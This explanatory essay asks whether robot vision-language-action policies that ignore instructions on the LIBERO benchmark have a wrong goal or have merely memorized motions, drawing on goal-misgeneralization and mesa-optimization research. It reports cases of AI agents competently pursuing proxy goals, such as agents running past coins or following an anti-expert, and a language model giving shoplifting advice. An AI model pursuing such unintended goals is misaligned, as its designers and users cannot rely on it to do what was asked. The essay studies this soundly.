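# Do robot policies that ignore their instructions have the wrong goal, or no goal at all?

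## How a robot policy comes to ignore its instructions

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot movements. Researchers usually build one on a pretrained vision-language model, which has learned to connect pictures with text, hoping that the robot will respond to ordinary sentences. In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported that many VLAs carry out the task that human operators demonstrated in a scene during training, even when the instruction asks for a different one. One explanation is that such a policy has learned the wrong goal. The other is that it has memorized motions and has no goal at all. Both explanations depend on how these policies learn and on what their training does and doesn't check.

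### What goes in, what comes out, and how the policy learns

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines a vision-language-action model as a system that takes images and an instruction as required inputs and directly outputs control commands. This excludes systems in which a language model only chooses from a set of ready-made skills. In *MANGO*'s (2026) formal description, the policy receives one or more camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint state at each control step, and it returns an "action chunk", the next few movements. Most policies use only current observations. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends adding past frames only where a task needs memory, partly because a long history can teach a policy to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

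*OpenVLA* (2024), for example, describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. The model takes one image and one instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", turns both into a single sequence of vectors, and passes it through a language model. It outputs seven numbers that describe a small change in the gripper's position and orientation and whether the gripper should open or close. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that the original version sorts each number into one of 256 bins and represents each bin with one of the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary, so it outputs a movement the same way it would output a word. OpenVLA-OFT, the variant from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that many later tests use, outputs continuous numbers instead. Two other models that recur in the evidence,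 π0 and π0.5, add a separate network, the "action expert", to generate continuous movements.

Nearly all of these policies learn by behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, with no reward signal. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer stores the image and the movement at every moment. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, write the standard objective as the minimum, over the whole dataset, of the average of

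−log π(action | image, instruction)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. The robot needs no trial and error, which *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) counts as both an advantage and a drawback, since the policy also cannot learn anything from its own attempts. The loss compares movements with recorded movements. No term in it checks whether the right object ended up in the right place.

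### LIBERO

Most of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how a robot learner carries knowledge from one task to the next. VLA researchers later adopted it as their common test. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by teleoperation. Each task has an instruction and a logical condition for success, such as the bowl being in the top drawer and the drawer being open. A simulated Franka Panda arm carries out the tasks, typically in 50 test runs per task, as in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

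The tasks fall into four suites. In all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only the bowls' positions tell them apart. LIBERO-Object has ten pick-and-place tasks, each with a different object. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places and changes only what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-100 varies objects, positions and goals together. VLA results usually report its ten long tasks, known as LIBERO-Long, as the fourth suite, and the other 90 are used for pretraining.

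Policies are tested on the same tasks they were trained on. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into its instruction, visual setting, objects, the objects' starting positions and the success condition. Of these, only the starting positions change between training and testing, by amounts too small to see. A policy can therefore score above 90% by reproducing something very close to what it saw in training, and we can't tell from the score whether it would respond to a different instruction in the same scene.

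An early experiment suggested that policies made little use of what their instructions meant. Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with strings such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well their policies learned the long tasks. They suspected that the sentence embeddings only distinguished one task from another. Those policies were small networks, much simpler than today's VLAs, so the result is better evidence about the benchmark than about current models.

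### Why the loss permits it

Picture a table with a basket and some groceries, among them a bottle of salad dressing and a can of soup. Every time the operators recorded this layout, they picked up the dressing and put it in the basket, and every recording carries the instruction to do so. How well can the image alone predict the next movement? In any dataset, the movements that go with an image are an average over the instructions that go with it:

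p(action | image) = Σ p(action | image, instruction) × p(instruction | image)

where the sum runs over all instructions. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) uses the same formula, with goals in place of instructions. For the grocery table only one instruction ever occurs, so its probability given the image is 1 and the sum shrinks to a single term:

p(action | image) = p(action | image, instruction)

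A policy that learns the left-hand side has also learned the right-hand side. It reaches the same loss as a policy that uses the instruction, so the training procedure cannot distinguish the two.

In general, adding the instruction to the image reduces the lowest achievable loss by the conditional mutual information between action and instruction given the image. This quantity measures how much the instruction helps to predict the movement once the image is known. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that it cannot exceed H(instruction | image), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. With one task per scene, that uncertainty is zero, so the instruction cannot reduce the loss. They trace the problem to the way people collect robot data. An operator repeats one task in one fixed scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the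 cabinet".

The equality holds only for pairs of image and instruction that occur in the data. The data never pair the grocery table with an instruction to fetch the soup, so the loss doesn't constrain what the policy does in that case. A policy that would fetch the soup and one that would fetch the dressing regardless of the instruction get the same loss. A policy can therefore ignore the instruction without increasing its loss, but this doesn't mean that a given policy will.

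### What happens when researchers take the language away

Lian and colleagues tested the argument by training VLAs on images alone, with the instructions masked out. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the image-only model succeeded in 44.6% of runs, against 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. They then repeated the exercise on LIBERO:

| Suite | With instructions | Images only |
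|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, and the instruction adds at most a few points to the success rate. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene, and a model without instructions does about as well as if it picked one of the ten at random. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* also reports that a policy without language scored close to the 10% chance level on LIBERO-Goal, both in completing the task and in a separate test of identifying the task from the first camera frame. On another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, where each scene identifies its task, removing language raised success by about 2.7 points.

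The third pilot used real-robot recordings from two more varied datasets, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The image-only model reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but 0.13 is about 60% higher, so in this data the instructions did carry information that the images lacked. In SimplerEnv, an unfamiliar simulated environment, the image-only model almost never succeeded, while the model with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time. They attribute the image-only model's failure to a visual shortcut that didn't work outside its training conditions. But a model that lacked information it needed would also fail, so this pilot is weaker evidence for the shortcut than the first two.

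All three pilots trained a model without instructions, and they show that a policy can do well on most of these tests without language. To find out whether an ordinary VLA, trained with instructions, ignores them, researchers blank or swap the instructions given to the finished model.

### Why training tends towards the image

If two solutions have the same loss, something else must determine which one training reaches, and the usual explanation is an imbalance in the data. Xu and colleagues note that a demonstration of T frames supplies T pairs of image and action but only one instruction. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts T in the hundreds or thousands and describes a second imbalance inside the network, where image tokens often outnumber language tokens by 10 to 100 times. OpenVLA turns its image into 256 vectors, while a short command takes up only a handful. LIBERO also repeats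 instructions across demonstrations, so a ten-task suite has 500 demonstrations but only ten distinct instructions.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from the same group, identify the action expert as a further cause. The vision-language model in a VLA starts out with a good command of language, but the action expert starts from random values and learns only from the lopsided robot data. They argue that it learns early to rely on visual cues, and that the gradients it sends back during training then damage the pretrained model's language ability.

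Lin and colleagues looked for the effect in a policy trained with instructions in the normal way, on short movements in a stated direction. They held the instruction fixed and changed the image. With the matching image, the predicted movement went the instructed way in 98% of 100 cases. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, that fell to 35%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the image largely determined the direction. Without any image, the figure was 63%. This is one fairly small model on very simple movements, and the percentages may not hold for whole tasks, but the result shows that a policy can neglect its instructions even when it was trained with them.

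The imbalance cannot be the whole cause. LIBERO-Goal has the same lopsided ratio of frames to sentences, yet VLAs reach 97.4% there, which they could not do without the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that one architecture completed the instructed task on 97% of trials where only the instruction identified it, and on 0% where the layout did. So one-task scenes seem to matter most, and the imbalance helps explain why policies learn to rely on vision in those scenes. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account, in which a scene allows many tasks, operators demonstrate a few of them, and fine-tuning ties the scene to those few. This learned link between how a scene looks and which task the robot carries out in it is called a scene-task association.

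### The soup and the salad dressing

After training, the arm is back in front of the grocery table, and its instruction is to pick up the soup. The can is in plain view and within reach, but the arm picks up the bottle of salad dressing and drops it in the basket.

The example simplifies cases from the literature. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" without changing the scene, and the models still tended to carry out the original action. Zhou and colleagues kept the instruction to pick up the salad dressing but replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, and the arm grasped the soup. This looks more like repeating a motion than searching for the dressing, although a policy that cannot tell the two containers apart would do the same.

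On the first reading, the arm at the grocery table has the wrong goal. Training has left it with something like "get the dressing into the basket", and it pursues that outcome whatever anyone says. On the second reading, the look of the table triggers a movement that the operators demonstrated there many times, and the bottle ends up in the basket only because it stands where the movement goes. Both readings predict the same behaviour as long as nobody moves the bottle.

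If the first reading is right, the arm is a small physical case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training data but is not the one its designers intended. This worries AI safety researchers because a more capable system could pursue such a goal to much greater effect. If the second reading is right, the arm's training data has a gap that more varied demonstrations might close, and its failure is poor evidence about what systems with goals would do.

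## What counts as goal misgeneralization

Whether the arm at the grocery table shows goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. Later work cites the definitions in two 2022 papers. Both papers grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. Neither discusses robot arms, so applying their definitions to a policy that copies recorded movements takes some care.

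### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still went to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

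The reward was correct throughout, since the game rewarded agents only for getting the coin. But getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training could distinguish the two goals. This case differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agents kept their skill. They dodged enemies in levels they had never seen, even though they were heading to the wrong place.

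An agent that simply runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than that, so it may have had a small influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

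Varying the coin's position during training reduced the misgeneralization, even when the variation was small. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent later went for coins anywhere in the level.

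A little variation in training is not always enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason. It defines a proxy goal as one that calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. A "distinguishing" level is one where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. The paper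 proves that if α ≤ ε, one of the acceptable policies will pursue the proxy perfectly after deployment, at the expense of the intended goal.

In CoinRun with 2% random coins, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of the reward available in training. The theorem shows only that such an agent could survive training, and in CoinRun it mostly didn't. At the grocery table, every recording shows the dressing, so α is zero and the condition holds even for perfect training (ε = 0). The theorem is about agents that learn from reward, but a cloned policy that always fetches the dressing goes unpenalized in the same way.

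### Langosco's definition: more like an agent than a device

Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the agent trains on the "intended objective", or intended goal, and the reward that it appears to optimize in a new environment the "behavioral objective", or behavioural goal. The behavioural goal is whichever goal best describes what a policy does, even if nothing inside the policy represents it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns low reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward".

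To make "appears to optimize" precise, they borrow a distinction between agents, which act towards a goal, and devices, which follow a rule from observation to action without any goal. Take a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run. It has two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over possible devices d

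For a run τ, p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ if an agent pursuing an unknown goal produced it, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of τ if some fixed rule produced it. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there.

The definition is exact but hard to use. It requires a prior over every possible goal, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. They computed the sums only for a small gridworld.

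### Shah's definition: able to do the right thing, but doing something else

Shah and colleagues start from any system that learns by scoring well on training data. Misgeneralization is possible whenever two settings of a network's parameters both score well in training but behave differently in the test setting. To pick out the cases that involve goals, they define three terms:

- A model is capable of a task in a setting if someone can quickly tune it to perform the task well there, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training further on a small amount of data. They call this definition provisional.
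- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a setting if, without any tuning, it performs the corresponding task well there.
- Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues' main addition to Langosco's definition is the capability requirement. If a model cannot carry out the intended goal in the new setting, they call the result a capability failure, even if its behaviour looks purposeful.

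They also list three features a good example should have. The model should behave well in training and then badly in deployment, without further training (misgeneralization). It should have clear capabilities that it visibly retains in deployment (robust capabilities). It should also achieve a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task in deployment (attributable goal). These criteria are stricter than the definition, and the difference matters for robots.

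### One agent, two failures

Shah and colleagues illustrate both kinds of failure with one agent, which other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. The agent gains reward for visiting the next sphere in the correct order and loses reward for visiting a wrong one, but it starts without information about the order. During training, an expert bot often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

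They then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it past every obstacle, losing more and more reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have noticed the mistake, since its inputs include the reward it has just received. This is goal misgeneralization, with "follow the partner" as the behavioural goal.

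In a separate test, the agent saw the world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. No goal describes that behaviour well, so it is a capability failure, meaning the policy doesn't competently do anything in the new situation. This also does less harm than following the anti-expert. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1, while one that follows the anti-expert collects a large penalty.

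Robot policies show both patterns. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested VLAs on 50 simulated tasks and found that, in unfamiliar conditions, the policies often had coherent intentions but struggled to carry them out. That is close to a capability failure with the right goal. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the policies mostly approached and picked up, competently, the object that went with the scene, even though the instruction asked for a different visible object.

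The distinction also affects what would fix the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a learned reward model. Better predictions would probably reduce its capability failures, but if the reward model is wrong, they could make matters worse, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

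### No inner goal required, and no reward either

Neither definition requires the policy to contain a goal. Langosco's compares two ways of describing a run from the outside, and Shah and colleagues state that theirs "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal". Later writing is often looser. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes the CoinRun agent as having learned the goal "go to the end of the level", which can sound like a claim about the agent's internals, though the experiment supports a claim about its behaviour. So by either definition, the robot could have the wrong goal even if nobody ever finds a representation of the dressing's destination inside the network.

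Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require reward either. One of their examples uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and involves no reinforcement learning. They showed it ten dialogues in which a computer works out sums such as "x + y − 3" by first asking the user for the two unknown values. The model behaved correctly on sums with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2" it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

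This example is the closest to the robot, and it has the same weakness. Every dialogue the model had seen included questions, so it may just have continued the pattern, much as an arm might repeat a motion. The definition, read literally, lets us call that pattern a goal, but doing so does little to help us predict what the model would do in other circumstances.

Behavioural cloning fits Shah's framework because its loss is a score on a dataset, which is all the framework requires. Shah and colleagues identify the intended goal with whatever the scoring function measures, but for the grocery table with an instruction to fetch the soup, there is no recording to compare with. The intended goal has to come from the instruction itself, and in LIBERO a success condition written for the new instruction can check whether the policy achieves it. The same check can stand in for Langosco's "test reward",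 although the policy never trained on it.

The training signal must also have been correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. They list it only as a possible example because its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favoured the harmful answer. In that case the fault would lie in the feedback. Robot recordings are usually a more reliable training signal, because the operator did what the instruction described.

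### The diversity condition

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary, but not sufficient, for goal misgeneralization. First, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training and stop correlating with it later. Scenes with only one task easily provide such a proxy. Second, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Without that diversity, they write, reinforcement learning tends to "memorize simple action sequences" that fail when the environment changes.

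The strongest reason in either paper to doubt that the robot has the wrong goal is how little its training data varies. CoinRun agents faced 100,000 different levels, so they could not succeed by memorizing a few routes. A LIBERO policy sees each task from nearly the same starting positions. From those data alone, we should expect it to memorize movements.

But VLAs rarely learn from those data alone. OpenVLA was trained on a far larger set of demonstrations before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO, and a policy could have learned from them to find and grasp objects wherever they are. It is less clear whether this skill survives fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues found in 2025 that training on robot actions can erode the reasoning ability of the underlying vision-language model. Flexible movement is a different ability, but their result makes a similar loss plausible.

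Langosco and colleagues also point out that varied levels were not enough to fix CoinRun, because the coin never moved. Varied levels taught the agent to play well, but it needed varied coin positions to learn what to aim for. Robot data can lack either kind of variety. If operators put the dressing in the basket from a hundred different starting positions and never touched the soup, the policy would probably learn a wrong goal. If every object always started in the same position, it would more likely memorize a motion. The condition is a claim about reinforcement learning, but it may hold even more strongly for behavioural cloning, which trains a policy only to copy movements.

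### How much does "capable" exclude?

If someone gave the grocery-table policy a handful of demonstrations of fetching the soup, it would almost certainly learn faster than a network that starts from random values, because it can already process images, steer the arm and close the gripper. Shah's capability clause requires only that faster learning. Read literally, it covers nearly any pretrained VLA on nearly any pick-and-place task. Even the agent with the upside-down view might meet it, if a little practice with flipped images restored its skill. That agent still doesn't count as a case of goal misgeneralization, because its behaviour fits no goal.

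Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the clause is unsettled. In an appendix they describe an assistant that books flights by weighing cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The assistant learns its weights from a customer's past choices, and happens to learn ones that favour expensive night flights. To decide what the assistant is capable of, they suppose that "quick tuning" means changing the three weights by hand. Under that assumption, it can pick the most expensive flight, but it cannot pick by a feature it has no weight for. They call the general question "thorny", and it is much harder for a VLA, whose parameters are not labelled.

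*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter standard, defining an agent as robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every possible shift in its environment. This idealization is useful for proving theorems, but no robot policy today would come near it, so under this standard goal misgeneralization in robots would be impossible by definition.

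The requirement that the policy visibly retain its capabilities is a better guide. The most convincing evidence would be that the same policy picks up the soup from the same table when someone words the instruction differently. Success after a few demonstrations would be weaker evidence, and success after extensive retraining would show almost nothing. Fetching soup in another scene would also help, although the policy might have memorized that scene as well.

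The clause also makes the two definitions disagree about a policy that cannot tell soup from dressing and reaches for whatever stands where the dressing used to be. Langosco's definition does not require the policy to be able to pursue the intended goal, so this policy could still count. Langosco et al. even suggest that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere. Under Shah's definition, the confused policy counts only if quick tuning would teach it the difference.

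### Does "do what was demonstrated" count as a goal?

If any description of behaviour counts as a goal, every policy has one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle and could be described as perfectly achieving the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. That goal is useless because any behaviour would satisfy its own version of it.

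"Do what the operator demonstrated here" is nearly as empty a goal for a cloned policy. It restates the training objective, and it fits an arm that has the goal of putting the dressing in the basket just as well as one that replays a motion. Shah et al.'s formal definition doesn't rule it out, because the word "non-trivial" appears only among the desiderata. Some of their examples also attribute goals generously. They suggest that an image classifier can be interpreted as having the goal of detecting snow if it labels any picture with snow as a wolf. On that reading, a policy that recognizes the grocery table and runs the matching movement could have the goal of recognizing tables, and every shortcut in machine learning would be goal misgeneralization.

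Abdel Sadek and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more narrowly. They write that it resembles shortcut learning, but with the emphasis on "shortcut reward functions" and not on shortcut policies. In practice, this means that the attributed goal should be an outcome in the world and should predict something new. "Get the dressing into the basket" passes because it predicts that the arm will follow the bottle if someone moves it, which we can test. If the policy is instead repeating the recorded motion, the gripper will close on empty air. Langosco's comparison applies the same idea, since a simple rule that explains the runs well raises p_dev and counts against describing the policy as an agent.

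A policy can count as misgeneralizing its goal even if its behaviour partly reflects the intended goal. In another of Shah's examples, an agent in a grid collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in long episodes after the monsters were gone. They gathered more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes, though their behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended goal. In a related example, an agent became so good at chopping trees that it wiped out the forest and earned almost nothing until it learned to chop less. Both behaviours came from ordinary learning on correct rewards. A robot policy might likewise respond partly to its instruction, and a test that counts only complete successes would miss that.

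### Mesa-optimization asks for more

Much of the worry about wrong goals began with a stronger idea. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer, and its objective the mesa-objective. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, so its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell. In their account, most living things, such as plants, carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while humans also plan towards goals of their own.

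Evan Hubinger explained the choice of a mechanistic definition in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He argued that search is a relatively simple procedure that generalizes well, so training may well produce it. A definition in terms of mechanism, he argued, lets researchers reason about how likely training is to produce search, which a purely behavioural definition would not.

Ngo and colleagues describe an intermediate case. They say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The goal and the predictions may be implicit in the network's weights, with no separate search procedure. They consider it an open question how far existing policies do this.

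Goal misgeneralization doesn't require mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that either can occur without the other. For example, a mesa-optimizer could have the right objective. Shah and colleagues classify mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization, but agree that the wider category doesn't require explicit search. Even if a robot's behaviour met every test for a wrong goal, that wouldn't be evidence that it plans, or that it would find new ways to get the dressing into the basket if someone blocked the usual one.

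### A checklist for robots

Researchers usually probe the question with an instruction swap, a test that keeps the scene and gives a different instruction that the robot could carry out there. For the result to count as goal misgeneralization in a sense worth caring about, these conditions should hold:

1. The demonstrations matched their instructions, so the training signal was correct.
2. The policy performs its training tasks well and fails the new instruction, without any further training.
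3. The policy is able to carry out the new instruction in that scene, or becomes able to after a change of wording or a few demonstrations. Langosco's definition omits this condition.
4. It still moves, grasps and places objects competently while it fails.
5. Some specific outcome other than the intended one describes its behaviour well, and that outcome predicts what the policy will do when objects move.
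6. A goal explains its movements better than a fixed motion or a rule triggered by the scene does.
7. Its training was varied enough that memorized movements could not account for its success. This is evidence about the likely cause and belongs to neither formal definition.

The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested did not follow the new instruction but still picked up objects, which is evidence about the second and fourth items. The policies picked up the original target from its original place, but that doesn't settle the fifth and sixth items, because a policy that repeats a motion would do the same.

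## What counts as memorization in a robot policy

A robot arm that fetches the salad dressing when someone asks for the soup may have memorized what to do at that table. Researchers often offer memorization as the alternative to a wrong goal, but they use the word for different things. A policy can memorize a single motion, a collection of motions along with the views in which they occurred, or only which task belongs to which scene, working out the movements afresh each time. All of these policies would fetch the dressing from its usual spot, but they would behave differently from one another if someone moved the bottle, took it away or replaced it with something else.

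### Replay, lookup and association

Trajectory replay means repeating a demonstrated motion to the same place, whatever is there now. In its purest form, the appearance of the table triggers the motion, and the policy stops using the camera after that.

A policy that does what I'll call action lookup in effect stores every recorded movement with the camera images from that moment. At each step it finds the stored images that most resemble the current view and carries out the short stretch of movement that followed them. This can look like a reaction to events. If someone slides the bottle from one recorded position to another while the arm is on its way, the best match changes and the arm turns towards the new position.

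A scene-task association settles only which task the policy carries out. The policy may still do so with a skill that adapts, such as finding a bottle and grasping it wherever it stands. At the grocery table, these policies would behave roughly as follows:

| What the policy learned | Bottle moved | Bottle removed | Soup can in the bottle's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One motion (trajectory replay) | Reaches for the old spot | Closes the gripper on air | Delivers the soup |
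| Motions stored with their views (action lookup) | Reaches for the recorded position that looks most similar, and succeeds if the bottle is near it | Carries out whichever recorded motion matches best | Probably delivers the soup, since most of the view is unchanged |
| The task for this scene, plus a skill that adapts (scene-task association) | Reaches for the bottle | Stalls, searches or reaches for something similar | Passes over the soup, if it can tell the two apart |

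Having a goal, in the ordinary sense, means adjusting what one does to bring about some outcome. Replay doesn't fit this, because its motion doesn't depend on whether the bottle is getting closer to the basket. Lookup does respond to the camera, but it selects movements by how well the view matches a recording, and the match can be excellent even when the bottle is lying on the floor.

The case that a policy has no goal is weaker for lookup than for replay. Suppose operators had recorded themselves picking up the bottle from every position on the table, and again after dropping it. A lookup policy would then follow the bottle around and retrieve it after a fall. Under a purely behavioural definition like Langosco's, it would seem to pursue an outcome in any situation the recordings covered. Only situations outside the recordings would reveal that the policy was matching views and not aiming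 at anything. Robot recordings are sparse, so in practice a small change to the scene is usually enough to expose this.

A policy that has memorized which outcome goes with a scene can still have a goal. If it adjusts its movements to bring that outcome about, it has the wrong goal whenever someone asks for a different one.

### Thirty recordings of a cup

The most direct evidence for lookup comes from a small experiment on a real robot. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the Diffusion Policy, a widely used method for learning from demonstrations. It takes no instruction. Guided by the camera images, it turns random numbers into a sequence of movements by removing noise step by step.

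Diffusion policies work with little training data, and He and colleagues wanted to know why. A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers usually keep training it well past the point where its error on held-out recordings starts to rise, which tends to give poor results in most of machine learning. When He and colleagues stopped training at the point of lowest held-out error, the policy could not accurately reproduce even the movements it had trained on.

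For the main experiment they trained a policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 evenly spaced positions, and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. One camera watched from a fixed point and another sat on the robot's wrist. They tested the policy in four conditions:

1. The cup stood between recorded positions.
2. Someone moved the cup slowly from one recorded position to another, through the empty square.
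3. Someone moved the cup gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
4. The cup stayed in a recorded position, but the researchers added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's picture with a photograph of a cat or a dog.

A policy that had learned how the reach depends on the cup's position should blend neighbouring motions when the cup stands between them. It should also get gradually worse as the cup moves away from familiar positions. To measure how closely the policy copied its recordings, He and colleagues defined a similarity score:

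S = 1 − s(τʳ, τ¹) / s(τ¹, τ²)

Here τʳ is the motion the policy produces, τ¹ is the recorded motion closest to it, and τ² is the second closest. The function s gives the average distance between matching points on two motions. Suppose the two closest recordings lie 10 cm apart. If the policy's motion lies 1 cm from the nearer one, the score is 0.9, and if it runs halfway between them, the score is 0.5. A perfect copy scores 1. The score doesn't measure whether the robot grasps the cup.

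In every condition, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its recorded motions. When the cup stood between positions, the arm followed one of the nearest recordings instead of a blend. With distractions in view, the score for the closest recording stayed near 1, and the policy tended to repeat the same one or two motions. It did so even when the fixed camera's picture showed a cat or a dog.

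I think the test with the cup between two recorded positions is better evidence of memorization than the cat and dog tests. A policy that has lost one of its two views still has to output something, and a familiar motion is reasonable even for a policy that generalizes well in other conditions. With the cup in plain view, the policy had all the information it needed to blend the two recorded motions, but it failed to do so.

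He and colleagues then built a policy that really is a lookup table, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small network turns each recorded moment into a short list of numbers, and slightly altered versions of the same moment get similar lists. At run time, ALT converts the current view in the same way, finds the nearest stored moment and carries out the movement that followed it. If no stored moment is close enough, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar.

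On the recorded cup positions, ALT and the diffusion policy both succeeded in every run on the real robot, while a cruder table that compares raw pixels succeeded in 63.3% of runs. ALT took about 9 milliseconds per decision and needed 45.5 MB of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. ALT's success shows that lookup is enough for the task. Evidence that the diffusion policy itself works by lookup has to come from the similarity scores, since any competent policy should succeed on the positions it trained on.

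The study covers one task, 30 demonstrations and a policy without language, so it doesn't directly show what a VLA does with an instruction. He and colleagues acknowledge the small scale, and some of their results suggest that the finding depends on it. They trained a diffusion model with about 9.5 million parameters on points from a star-shaped curve. With 20 points it reproduced roughly those points, and with 100,000 it learned the whole star. In similar tests with an ellipse, the model sometimes filled in short gaps even when trained on few points, and they conclude that memorization is "not absolute" where data are locally dense. OpenVLA was pretrained on far more than 30 demonstrations, but the LIBERO demonstrations used for fine-tuning vary little, so the policy may well look up motions there while generalizing elsewhere.

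### What LIBERO-PRO found when objects moved

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues tested for memorization in three VLAs that score above 90% on the standard benchmark (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5). They replaced the target object with an unrelated one, moved it, removed it, or replaced the instruction with nonsense, and they report that the arm's path stayed nearly identical each time. Reaching for a removed object is what we would expect from trajectory replay, and it is hard to reconcile with any goal that involves the object.

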